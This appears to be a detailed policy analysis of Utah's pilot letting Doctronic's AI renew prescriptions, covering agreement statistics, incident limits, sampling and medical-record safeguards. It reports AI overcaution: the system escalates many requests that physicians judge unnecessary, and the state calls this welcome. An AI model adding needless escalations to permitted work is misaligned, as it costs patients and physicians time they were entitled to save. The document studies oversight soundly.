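| First physician wants more information, second approves | About 6% of recommendations | About 4 |
| Neither physician approves on the information available | About 3% of recommendations | About 2 |
| **AI escalates** | 28% of requests | 28 |
| Physician agrees with the escalation | 69% of reviewed clinical escalations | Up to 19 |
| Physician finds the escalation overly cautious | 31% of reviewed clinical escalations | Up to 9 |

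The last two counts are maximums because Fierce Healthcare applies those percentages only to "clinical escalations", and some of the 28 cases may have gone to a physician for another reason, such as a patient's request.

The two cases that neither physician approved may not be errors. A physician who asks for a kidney test may find a normal result and renew the drug. But the AI would have renewed it without the test, and in Phase Two the pharmacy would have received the order before anyone asked for the test. If the next 1,000 patients each made one request and the percentages stayed the same, the AI would send about 720 renewals. A first reviewer would want more information on about 65 of them, and a second reviewer would agree in about 22 of those cases.

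The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician could only raise it. Approved renewals got no second review, which might have turned some agreements into disagreements. If two physicians each queried 9% of renewals at random, at least one would approve more than 99% of the renewals, but both would approve only 83%. The 91% figure is therefore the better measure of how often a physician would have approved the AI's decision.

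The state attributes the gap between the two figures to ordinary disagreement among physicians. This probably explains part of it, since the second physician usually thought the first had been too demanding. But the second physician upheld the request for more information in about a third of the queried cases. If the first physicians had been querying renewals at random, the second would have upheld far fewer, perhaps 9%. The first physicians therefore probably had good reason for many of their queries, unless the second physicians knew of the first request and were reluctant to contradict a colleague.

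Even 97% would be below Legion's 98% threshold, though Legion's service covers different drugs and its agreement may have a different rule for counting requests for more information.

Neither news report gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The number matters because a smaller sample makes the results less certain. If there were 250 requests, the AI recommended about 180 renewals, and the true rate at which the first physician agreed with the AI could plausibly be from 86% to 94%. With 2,250 requests, the range would be about 90% to 92%.

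According to slides that the Office prepared for the Medical Licensing Board, posted by the State of Utah, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The slides probably date from June 18, when Boyd updated the board on the early pilots, as recorded in the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The comparison would be useful, but the slides give no numbers. It also requires two physicians to review the same ordinary cases independently, and the second reviews that Fierce Healthcare describes covered only cases the first physician had already queried.

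The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies in the programme to publish this comparison every quarter, with a general description of the disputed cases and a measured rate of disagreement between human reviewers. The descriptions would help a lot, because a disagreement over vitamin C matters much less than one over a blood thinner.

### Caution and its cost

The AI's most common apparent mistake was escalating patients who did not need it. The Office wrote in the data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it was not rushing to reduce it. That is the right priority, since a wrong renewal can put a patient in the hospital, which is much worse than the time an unnecessary escalation usually takes.

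Doctronic has more reason to want fewer escalations, because each one uses a physician's time. If the company adjusted the AI to approve every request that physicians thought it had been overly cautious to escalate, its approval rate would rise from 72 to as many as 81 per 100 requests. It would be hard to limit the change to those requests, so the AI would probably also start approving some that it had been right to escalate. The 91% would no longer describe the system in use.

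Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, warned in a commentary cited by TechTarget that a vendor may be able to significantly change an AI system after it has been accepted, without another review. Reviewing a new set of cases after each major change would address much of this risk.

### What agreement cannot show

Ben, from the earlier example, asks for more naproxen without mentioning that a hospital has found an ulcer. The AI recommends renewal. A physician reads the interview, sees nothing wrong and agrees, so the case would count as a success in the pilot's results.

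Concordance, the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, can't detect this kind of error. The data sheet reports whether physicians found a renewal appropriate "based on the information the AI had gathered", in Fierce Healthcare's words. A careful reviewer may notice that the AI didn't ask about bleeding, but cannot tell from a transcript that a patient gave a wrong answer. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that Alan Smith, who chairs the Medical Licensing Board, said at its May 21 meeting that the AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients may leave things out intentionally or by accident.

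Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, so this is not a reason to demand perfection from the AI. Still, a doctor who speaks to the patient may draw out missing information, as the clinicians did in Doctronic's study, while a reviewer who only reads the AI's interview has less chance to do so.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which benefits from a high agreement rate, and they saw the AI's recommendations before making their own decisions. They may still have been conscientious, and they queried 9% of the recommendations, which suggests they were not simply approving everything. The Office has begun an outside evaluation and plans to have the company's data checked, but neither Fierce Healthcare nor the slides give results from either.

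A fairer test would have independent physicians question a random group of the same patients without seeing the AI's answers, then compare the physicians' decisions with the AI's. This would cost more than reading transcripts, but a few hundred patients would be enough to show whether the AI often misses things a physician would find.

The pilot has also not measured what happened to patients after their renewals, so nobody knows whether the renewals that the AI and the physicians agreed on were right. It makes sense to leave measures such as savings and better adherence for later phases, but side effects, hospital visits and changes to patients' medicines are evidence about safety. Doctronic could contact patients after 30 and 90 days to ask about these.

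The overall agreement rate can also be high even if the system performs poorly on particular drugs. Suppose 90% of renewals were for common blood-pressure drugs and statins, and the rest were for blood thinners. If physicians agreed with 95% of the renewals in the first group but only 60% in the second, the overall rate would still be 91.5%. Neither news report breaks the results down by drug.

### The incident record

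In its update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. The Office had received two monthly reports by then. Doctronic rated no disagreement between its AI and the physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

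This is better than a record with injuries in it, but a small pilot can easily have no serious incidents even if the service is not very safe. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, with 95% confidence. For 250 cases, the original size of Phase One, this gives:

3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%

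The rule works because rare events often don't appear in small samples. If 1.2% of renewals led to a serious incident, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be 0.988 to the power of 250, or about 5%. A higher rate would very probably have produced at least one incident, though a lower rate might well have produced none.

The 1.2% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. But the limit is too high to be reassuring for a service that may grow to tens of thousands of patients. At a rate of 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would lead to 120 serious incidents. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, Doctronic would need about 3,000 renewals without a serious incident.

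The change to counting by medication group could lower the upper limit on the rate of serious incidents. If nine groups each reached 250 prescriptions with no serious incident, the limit for the service as a whole would fall to about 0.13%. It would still be 1.2% for each group, and much higher for a rarely requested drug. After ten renewals of a drug without an incident, for example, the true rate for that drug could still be as high as 26%.

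The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many people returning almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. This suggests that patients like the service, but also that the 250 prescriptions may come from considerably fewer than 250 people. Three renewals for one healthy patient are weaker evidence of safety than one renewal for each of three patients.

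The accuracy of the calculation also depends on how fully harms are reported, and Doctronic does not have to ask patients whether a renewal harmed them. Even if every harm were reported, the rate of harm could be higher once physicians no longer stop dangerous renewals in advance.

### What a sample would catch

The pilot was probably still in Phase One in the autumn. A question-and-answer page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the move to Phase Two as a future decision. The page is undated, but it also covers pilots that Utah added that autumn. It is unclear whether the Office has since approved the move or extended the agreement beyond October.

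Physician review becomes a much weaker safeguard in Phase Three, when physicians will review only 5 to 10% of renewals each month. If the AI makes five dangerous errors in a month and physicians review a random 10% of its renewals, they have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. Each error has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or 59%.

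| Dangerous errors in a month | Chance that a 5% sample includes at least one | Chance that a 10% sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5% | 10% |
| **5** | 23% | 41% |
| **10** | 40% | 65% |
| **30** | 79% | 96% |

These figures hold only if a physician recognises every error in the sample. If physicians recognised only half of them, the results for a 10% sample would be no better than those in the 5% column. Physicians would probably miss nearly all errors like Ben's, where the interview looks normal.

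Sampling is a reasonable way to track common problems. If the AI started skipping questions about allergies, a sample of a few hundred interviews would show it quickly. But sampling is a poor way to find rare, serious mistakes, and even when it finds one, the patient may already have taken the drug for weeks.

Doctronic could have physicians review every blood-thinner renewal and very few vitamin B12 renewals, for about the same amount of work as sampling all drugs at the same rate. The signed agreement sets only an overall percentage, but the Office could require rates that vary by drug as an additional safeguard.

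## Whether a renewal can be decided without the full medical record

The signed agreement requires Doctronic to check pharmacy records but not medical records. If a hospital had diagnosed a patient with an ulcer before he asked to renew his naproxen, neither the AI nor a physician reading its interview would know about the ulcer unless he mentioned it. To address this, the Office recommended in May 2026 that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records, without making this a condition of renewal.

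### What a dispensing record leaves out

Surescripts' dispensing history lists the drugs pharmacies have supplied to a patient, usually with the strength, quantity, date and prescriber. It can show that Ana collects her lisinopril on time, that a doctor has raised the dose, or that she has started another drug that interacts with it.

An electronic health record (EHR), which a clinic or hospital keeps, also covers the patient's condition. In its memorandum of May 6, 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls the EHR "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts history "a fill record". According to the Office, an EHR may add:

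- laboratory results, such as kidney function, liver enzymes and blood sugar
- blood pressure and heart rate, which may show that a drug is now lowering them too far
- new diagnoses that the patient may not mention, such as kidney disease, or bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant
- bad reactions to drugs, including a reaction to a single dose
- discharge summaries and specialists' notes, which may show that a doctor stopped or changed a drug
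- clinicians' own concerns, for example that a patient is skipping doses

It is especially hard for Doctronic's AI to detect that a patient has been taken off a drug, because pharmacies record what they dispense and may never learn that a hospital doctor told the patient to stop taking it.

A single laboratory value can reverse the decision to renew. Suppose Ana also takes metformin for type 2 diabetes. Her kidneys clear the drug from her body, and if they fail, it can contribute to lactic acidosis, a rare but often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors therefore check kidney function at least once a year with a blood test that gives an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood. The US labelling for metformin sets these thresholds for people already taking it:

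| eGFR (mL/min/1.73 m²) | What the prescriber should do |
|---|---|
| **45 or above** | Continue, if nothing else has changed |
| **30 to 44** | Reassess whether the benefits outweigh the risks |
| **Below 30** | Stop metformin |

Ana had the test two months ago. Her eGFR was 28, but nobody has told her. Her pharmacy history shows no problems. The proposal that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to the agreement requires the AI to ask about "completion of appropriate surveillance laboratory tests", and Ana truthfully answers that she has had hers. The proposal does not require the AI to obtain the result, so the AI could follow the workflow exactly and give her another 90 days of a drug she should stop taking.

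Ana does not know the result, so a better interview could not catch the problem, but even very simple software could if it had access to the result.

### How other prescribers manage

The Office argues that clinicians often renew drugs without a full record. By 2021, about 96% of US acute care hospitals outside the federal system and 78% of office-based physicians used certified EHR systems, but many of them exchange information poorly. Emergency doctors may know what a patient takes only from Surescripts data or from the patient. For years, telehealth companies have renewed long-term drugs for patients whose earlier records they usually cannot see.

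The closest precedent is the emergency refill that a Utah pharmacist may give without a prescriber's approval, under rule R156-17b-612(14). Most states have a similar rule, and only Arizona and Oklahoma restrict it to declared emergencies, according to a legal review that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites. Some of these laws are named after Kevin Houdeshell, an Ohio man who died in 2014 after he ran out of insulin over a holiday. Doctronic's AI could not have renewed his insulin, because the drug is not on its formulary.

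An emergency refill can be as large as an AI renewal, but it only covers the patient until a prescriber can decide whether to renew, while the AI's renewal replaces that decision. Emergency refills are therefore a better precedent for giving a short supply to someone who has run out than for repeated 90-day renewals.

The Office accepts that the comparison is "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model". Emergency doctors can examine the patient and measure vital signs. Pharmacists can talk to the patient face to face, and may remember them.

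The Office also concedes that missing information generally matters most in chronic care, the setting its own pilot targets. Whether a dose is still right depends on what has happened since the last visit, and the Office writes that neither one Surescripts search nor one AI interview "reliably captures" this.

### Require the record, encourage it or change nothing

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set out three options.

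| Option | What Doctronic would have to do | If the patient declines |
|---|---|---|
| **A: require** | Retrieve the patient's EHR, or arrange a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit and start a record of its own | No AI renewal |
| **B: encourage** | Recommend EHR retrieval or, alternatively, a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit | The AI may still renew, but Doctronic must record the reason for declining |
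| **C: no change** | Nothing new | Not applicable |

Under options A and B, Doctronic could retrieve records through TEFCA, a federally backed framework that lets separate health record networks exchange information.

The Office chose option B. It objected that option A would exclude patients with no regular provider, who make up 9.7% to 25% of US adults, depending on the survey, and 22.1% in Utah. But these patients could still take the free appointment. Option A would exclude only people whose records Doctronic cannot retrieve and who also decline the appointment, and the Office does not estimate how many would. The 22.1% figure therefore greatly overstates the likely loss of access, unless most people decline the free appointment.

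Option A, officially named "Hard EHR Requirement", is also weaker than it sounds. A record that begins with one video call contains no kidney results unless the clinician orders a test or obtains old results. If Ana chose the appointment instead of record retrieval, the clinician might never learn her eGFR.

The Office describes option A as the closest to what critics of the pilot want, but the critics asked for more. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and wanted medical professionals to review all such proposals before they went ahead. All three options keep the pilot running, and none would make physician review of each renewal permanent.

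### Whether the reasons for encouragement hold up

The Office argues mainly that requiring an EHR would improve safety only modestly, because the formulary already excludes the drugs for which the record would matter most. It lists "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring" among the exclusions and cites the agreement, but the signed agreement contains no such exclusion.

The drug list also contradicts the claim. Nineteen of the 42 cardiovascular entries in Schedule C are diuretics, ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril, or closely related drugs, alone or in combination. Doctors normally check kidney function, potassium or other blood salts in patients who take them. The Office's first example of a useful laboratory value is creatinine, which laboratories use to calculate eGFR. The Office names metformin, which is on the formulary, as a drug for which creatinine matters.

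If the Office meant only drugs that need unusually close monitoring, such as warfarin, it could fairly have argued that the formulary excludes the riskiest ones. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, told Marketplace that most of the pilot's drugs are low risk. But excluding the riskiest drugs does not show that the full medical record adds little for the drugs that remain.

Mello also warned about scope creep. Doctronic hopes to add more diabetes drugs once the system has proved safe, which would further weaken the argument based on the formulary.

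The pilot's first results give another reason to think the full record could add useful information. Reviewing physicians sometimes queried renewals that the AI had recommended because a laboratory result was missing, even though the drugs were on the approved list. An EHR might not have answered every query, since some patients may not have had the test.

The Office also points to physician review in Phase One, but that safeguard is temporary, and a physician who reads the interview won't find Ana's eGFR in it either.

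The Office's second reason is that patients under option B would be in a position "comparable to, rather than substantially worse than" that of patients who renew through any of several established channels. This may be true of some telehealth services. It is less convincing for primary care, where a hurried clinician may not read the record but can open it when something looks odd. The Office gives no error rates for any of these channels, so the comparison shows that renewing with limited information is common, but not whether it is safe.

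Finally, the Office expects option B to produce useful data. Patients' reasons for declining would show whether the obstacle is privacy, technology or the lack of an earlier provider, which could be useful well beyond the pilot. The Office also hopes to learn how safe AI renewals are in ordinary use, where patients who choose the service may differ from those who do not.

The most informative test, which the memorandum does not propose, would use patients who share their records. A physician would decide on each renewal from the AI's interview alone, then read the patient's EHR and decide again. For each drug, the percentage of decisions that changed would measure how much the record adds. Comparing patients who share their records with patients who decline would be less reliable, because the two groups may differ in health.

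Encouraging the use of an electronic health record without requiring it is reasonable for loratadine or vitamin B12, where the record would rarely change the decision, but it is a poor policy for metformin. The Office should have set the requirement by drug, which it began to do later in the same memorandum.

### The proposals for particular drugs

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about several drugs on the formulary. After consulting clinical experts, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic document the following safeguards.

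| Drug | Before or at renewal | Continuing checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Flecainide** | Remove from the formulary, along with similar heart-rhythm drugs | None needed |
| **Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel** | Ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures; send any "yes" to a physician | First supply limited to 30 days; physician visit at about day 90, with a check of kidney function and whether the patient still needs the drug; physician review twice a year; current laboratory values on file before release |
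| **Prednisone, methylprednisolone and similar steroids** | No AI renewal of short courses with a falling dose | For long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter, covering blood sugar, bone density and suppression of the adrenal glands |
| **Chlorthalidone** | A basic metabolic panel, which measures kidney function and blood salts, on file within 30 days of the first refill | Physician visit at day 90 to recheck blood salts and blood pressure |

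The blood thinners have "current laboratory values required on file as a precondition to release." This is effectively option A, but stricter, because a telehealth appointment alone would not satisfy it. The Office thus decided that the record was optional in general but some of its contents were essential for particular drugs. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the claim that the formulary had already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring.

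Removing flecainide was right. In a large trial in the late 1980s, the drug increased deaths among heart attack survivors with mild rhythm problems. The other drugs in a patient's dispensing record might suggest a past heart attack, but the record would not include the diagnosis.

The steroid rule also fixes a mismatch in treatment length. Methylprednisolone often comes in a six-day pack with a dose that falls each day, but the AI's shortest renewal is 30 days.

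The choice of drugs is otherwise uneven, perhaps because the Office was responding to particular complaints instead of reviewing the formulary systematically. Chlorthalidone would require a blood test, but furosemide and spironolactone would not, although both can disturb potassium levels. The bleeding questions would apply to clopidogrel but not to ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the list that can cause serious bleeding.

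Naproxen and similar painkillers appear in the proposals only as drugs that interact with blood thinners, so Ben, who takes naproxen alone, would get no special screening for bleeding. The proposals would not require the AI to look for his ulcer in the hospital's records unless he agreed to share them under option B.

### What became binding

Only the removal of flecainide clearly became part of the contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists that removal among the changes to Doctronic's agreement on its FAQ page, which was online in October 2026, five months after the memorandum. The list does not include blood tests, a schedule of visits or a duty to seek an EHR.

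Some evidence suggests that the Office went further. The State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board list "Improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" and "Clarification of process on certain drugs" among its enhancements to the pilot. The slides do not include the wording of either or show whether either was already in force.

Both accounts could be correct. Section 6(B) of the agreement requires Doctronic to follow any safeguard that the Office prescribes, so the Office could have imposed the blood tests by letter without amending the agreement. But the Office wrote in the memorandum that the new requirements "should be incorporated into the regulatory mitigation agreement", and it has apparently not published an amendment to do this. Doctronic most likely adopted at least some of the safeguards as operating rules. Patients and pharmacists cannot check which ones, so a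 pharmacist who receives an AI renewal for apixaban cannot tell whether anyone was supposed to look at the patient's kidney function first.

Doctronic's description could also mislead patients about what information the AI has. Doctronic says on its formulary page that the AI reviews each renewal against "your full medication history". A patient could easily mistake this record of drugs for a medical history.

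### The critics' response

Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the Office a week after the date on the memorandum and supported the board's call for suspension. The group did not mention the memorandum or the three options, but it rejected their premise that the state can treat renewals as low risk. It argued that a renewal often requires someone to judge whether laboratory work is overdue or the patient's condition has changed.

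The proposed safeguards did not satisfy Alan Smith, the board's chair, either. Two months after the memorandum, he still cited blood thinners as a danger when he spoke to Perrone. Boyd said in the same story that Doctronic had so far been overly cautious. That is reassuring about cases in which the AI has information that suggests a problem. In Ana's case it would have none, because her answers and pharmacy history both look normal.

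Giving the AI access to medical records would answer part of the critics' objection, since software can compare an eGFR with a threshold as well as a physician can. It would not satisfy Public Citizen, which wants a licensed clinician to review each patient's circumstances even when the AI has the same information.

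## Whether the state can supervise what it has permitted

Most of the safeguards in the Doctronic agreement work only if the Office enforces them. The Office decides when the company may leave Phase One, whether a plan to fix a problem is good enough, and whether the pilot continues. But its job is also to get more AI into use. The 2024 Act required the learning laboratory to encourage AI "development" in Utah, and in 2026 the Utah Legislature changed that word to "responsible deployment".

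The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes its sandbox differently to applicants and to the public. Its guide for applicants presents the sandbox as a way to "clear regulatory hurdles and provide support for companies". Its public page, *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, calls safety "the entry price, not a bonus".

The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar mix of duties, promoting air travel as well as making it safe, until Congress dropped the duty to promote in 1996 after a fatal crash. Boyd thinks his office is in the right place. He told Fierce Healthcare, in *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, that the Department of Commerce "draws and redraws" the lines between what different health professionals may do "all the time". That is true, but deciding who may do a job is different from checking whether software does it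 safely. It is fairer to judge the Office by what it has done, because a mixed mandate doesn't prove that it is lax.

### The dispute over consultation

In its April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the service was live. The state's directors did not dispute this in their reply, but said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Both accounts can be true, but the directors did not name the reviewers, so outsiders cannot judge how independent they were.

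The Office later gave the board a partial list of its healthcare advisory group. The 12 people on the State of Utah slides include at least five physicians, a pharmacist, a state legislator and a partner at the investment firm SpringTide Ventures. They also include Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who has publicly warned about liability and scope creep, which suggests that the Office did not choose only enthusiasts. It is unclear whether any of the 12 reviewed Doctronic's proposal.

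The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no legal duty to consult the board, but it could easily have told the board about the agreement. The board advises the Division, whose director signed the agreement. In the proposal attached to the agreement that the Office posted, Doctronic promised to share its benchmark results with "the state medical board" and said the pilot would help the board write policies. The parties did not tell the board about this promise before they signed.

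Boyd briefed the board on March 19, almost five months after the signing. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) agenda for that meeting has the item "AI Office – Doctronic", and the directors later wrote that he had explained the pilot's safeguards there. Few members may have heard him. The minutes of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) list six members as present and eight as absent, and seven of those eight signed the letter a month later. (One of the seven, William Hamilton, moved to approve the previous minutes, so he must have joined at some point.)

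These absences may help explain why the letter did not mention that physicians were reviewing every renewal, but they don't fully explain it, because the chair and vice-chair attended the meeting and also signed the letter.

The directors also objected to how the board produced its letter. In a footnote, they wrote that the board may make such recommendations only in public meetings, and that doing business elsewhere "sidesteps the Open and Public Meetings Act's intent". The board had no regular meeting scheduled between March 19 and May 21, so the 11 members probably agreed on the letter privately. The objection is reasonable, since the public should be able to watch a state board decide something this important. But the footnote cites only the Act's purpose section and does not identify a specific rule that the members broke.

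The complaint was also awkward for the state to make, because the Office and the Division had kept a signed agreement quiet for more than ten weeks. The open-meetings law does not cover such a contract, but the public had at least as much interest in the agreement as in the letter.

### The working group

The directors offered to let the board review the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists. Boyd attended the board's next regular meeting, in May (Utah Medical Licensing Board minutes, 2026). A later agenda included time to discuss how best to advise the Office and which experts it should engage (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026).

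The idea of a joint group seems to have come from the board. According to Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) minutes dated July 16, the chair, Alan Smith, asked whether the board was allowed to suggest one, as either a working group or a peer review committee. In August, Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the group existed and said, "We don't want a sense that there's any kind of infighting."

*AI in Clinical Medicine*, a set of slides from the State of Utah, lists three tasks for the group: reviewing what each AI system would be allowed to do, examining the evidence on competence and monitoring, and making recommendations to the board. Although Utah had by then been running an AI prescribing service for months, the slides also list gaps in the current system, including the lack of a defined route for board review and of a standard way to report near misses and adverse events.

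The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that the group meets regularly with the office's staff, and that companies must revise their proposals in response to feedback from the group and other reviewers. This improves on what happened with Doctronic. But the group cannot block a pilot, because it advises the board, which itself only advises the Division.

The board may also have too much to read. In its slides, the Office asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The Office expects a full proposal to run 20 to 50 pages, so if all of them became full proposals, a board that normally meets every two months would have 800 to 2,000 pages to read.

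Doctronic has only loosely kept its promise to share its benchmark results. The slides shown to the board described the early data as good but gave no figures, though the board could find some in the data sheet the state released in May.

### What the Office has done with its powers

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relies mainly on Doctronic's monthly reports for information. About three months into the service, the Office found the first two reports in "substantial compliance" with the contract. It now says that it verifies the key figures in such reports "rather than accepting them", but it probably did not do so at first. The May results came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the Office's slides to the board list third-party validation of the data as an enhancement to the pilot.

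The Office also seems to have overlooked, or approved without saying so publicly, a departure from the contract that anyone could have spotted without data. Doctronic had agreed that patients would pay nothing for identity verification. In January, Medical Economics reported that the company was charging $4 per renewal, which it said covered identity verification and retrieving medical records. The Office's update did not mention the fee. The fee is small, but anyone comparing the advertised price with the agreement should have asked about it.

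Since May 6, 2026, the Office has also had to audit each pilot regularly. H.B. 320 does not define "regularly". It uses the definition of an audit in the state's public-records law, which is a systematic examination of records or of a programme's operations. This definition does not require an outside auditor or contact with patients.

The Office says in *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* that its audits rely on the reporting built into each agreement. These audits can show whether Doctronic counted correctly and followed its procedures, but they are much less likely to identify a patient who had a bleed and never told the company. Complaints could reveal some of these cases, and the Office says that patients' experiences inform its audits.

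The Office has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic, but no results seem to be public. It also expects companies to publish a quarterly report stating the pilot's current phase and the results that justified any move to a new one. Doctronic's service began in December, so the company should have published about three reports by the autumn, but the May data sheet appears to be the only one. Doctronic may not have been obliged to publish them, because the signed agreement does not require public reports.

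The Office has made better use of its power to change the terms. It removed two drugs, pressed Doctronic to rewrite its terms of service, and required 250 reviewed prescriptions in each medication group before that group can advance. The last change probably made an existing company practice binding, which was worthwhile because Doctronic could otherwise have stopped at any time.

The Office does not appear to have used its power to end the agreement, and it refused the board's request for a suspension. The directors called their authority to modify or cancel the pilot "absolute", which is accurate under the contract. But cancelling would cut off patients without notice, embarrass an office that has publicised the pilot, and leave legislators with less data. The threat of cancellation is therefore credible if the AI seriously harms someone, but not if a report is late.

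The Office's most useful power has been its control over when physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance. In July, Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon, but in August the pilot was still in Phase One, with physicians checking renewals before they reached the pharmacy. The Office may have been willing to make the company wait, or too few patients may have used the service.

### Whether the agreement is still in force

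The agreement's first term ended around October 24, 2026. To get the one extension the contract allows, Doctronic had to apply at least 30 days earlier, by about September 24, and the Office had to decide before the term expired.

On October 24, the Office's FAQ still described any continuation as "a decision this office has to make". Neither the Office nor Doctronic appears to have announced a decision since.

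The service has probably continued. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a blog post from December 1, describes the pilot in the present tense as running under a regulatory mitigation agreement. Doctronic's terms of service also still covered Utah renewals in late November. Neither source proves that the service continued, since a blogger may not have checked the dates and a company may leave old terms online. But operating without the agreement would be a large risk for Doctronic, so the Office most likely granted an extension and did not publicise it.

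If the agreement did lapse, Doctronic might still be able to offer something like Phase One, because a licensed physician approves each renewal. The physicians would then have to follow all the ordinary telehealth rules, including those that require them to keep medical records and forbid prescribing from a questionnaire alone. Doctronic would also have owed the Office a final report, covering any injuries and lawsuits, by about November 23. With an extension, that report is not due until the extension ends.

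H.B. 320 allows two 12-month extensions, so a pilot could run for three years. Doctronic's agreement still provides for a "single extension", so a second, running until October 2028, would need a written amendment. Even the first extension would run past the Act's scheduled repeal in July 2027. The parties have amended the agreement, but there is no sign that they have replaced it.

The Office's annual report to the legislature, due before November 30, should answer some of these questions, because H.B. 320 now requires it to cover the agreements the Office has signed. The report is public, but the 2026 edition does not seem to have been online by early December. The Office may have given it to the committee without posting it. The delay matters more than usual because this would be the first annual report written since Doctronic's service began.

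### What changed in the later agreements

Utah's later agreements are stricter than Doctronic's in several ways. Legion Health's agreement, from early 2026, covers only maintenance psychiatric drugs and excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives). In a fact sheet, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy contrasts this "narrowly tailored" approach with Doctronic's list of nearly 200 drugs. Legion must also meet set rates of agreement with physicians, which Doctronic's signed agreement does not require.

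In October 2026, the state announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for adult women. Neither had begun by October 8, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The third company, Nolla Health, is allowed to use AI to diagnose mild and moderate acne and prescribe creams and gels. This goes further than Doctronic's agreement, because the AI can start a patient on a new drug. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, notes that all three could eventually provide care without human review.

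| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the AI may do** | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe topical treatments |
| **Review before the prescription goes out** | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| **Agreement needed to advance** | None stated | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
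| **Review of every case afterwards** | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Next 500 patients |
| **Final stage** | 5 to 10% sample each month | Random sample each month | Regular sample of at least 10% |
| **Deadline for reporting severe harm** | None | None in the Office's summary | 24 hours |

Nolla's AI must hand over the case if it meets a hard stop, such as pregnancy, breastfeeding, severe acne or a patient under 18. It also cannot prescribe any oral drug, such as isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. These limits make Nolla's pilot, in which an AI writes first prescriptions, less alarming than it might sound. An acne cream prescribed by mistake will usually irritate the skin, while a mistaken renewal of apixaban could kill someone.

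The sources differ on some of Nolla's terms. The Office says two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and reviews in the second stage are weekly. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage and daily reviews in the second. The Office was describing this type of pilot in general, so Nolla's own agreement may differ.

"Independent" may also mean only that the two physicians are independent of each other. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so the company helps judge its own AI.

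The 95% threshold is not very demanding for Nolla, which says that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. The rule on hard stops is stricter, but the first stage is too small to test it well. By the rule of three, an AI that missed no hard stops among 100 patients who had one could still miss up to about 3% of hard stops in the long run, and most of Nolla's first 100 patients will probably not have one. The Office says that a company must meet the standard "across hundreds of cases", which would be a better test, but 100 patients seem too few to supply that many.

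Some of the new terms respond to problems with Doctronic's pilot. The Office now says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, as Doctronic's terms once did. They must also have insurance that explicitly covers the AI, or insure themselves, before they enrol any patients. Nolla worked with the medical board before its launch, according to its press release.

### The outside evaluators

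Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the October announcement also introduced outside evaluators. The Office says independent auditing firms and academic health organisations will review the AI's decisions, with patients' identities removed, and try to break its safeguards. Evaluators approved by the Office will also vet new proposals before it signs any agreement.

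The use of outside evaluators is probably the most important change, because the Office previously depended mainly on companies to assess themselves. How much it helps depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, which the Office does not explain. If each company hires its own from an approved list, an evaluator who is too critical may lose business. The Office could avoid this by assigning the evaluators itself and publishing their reports in full.

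Evaluators who see only the AI's records would still miss what patients didn't tell it. The Office should let evaluators contact a sample of patients and check their medical records with their consent.

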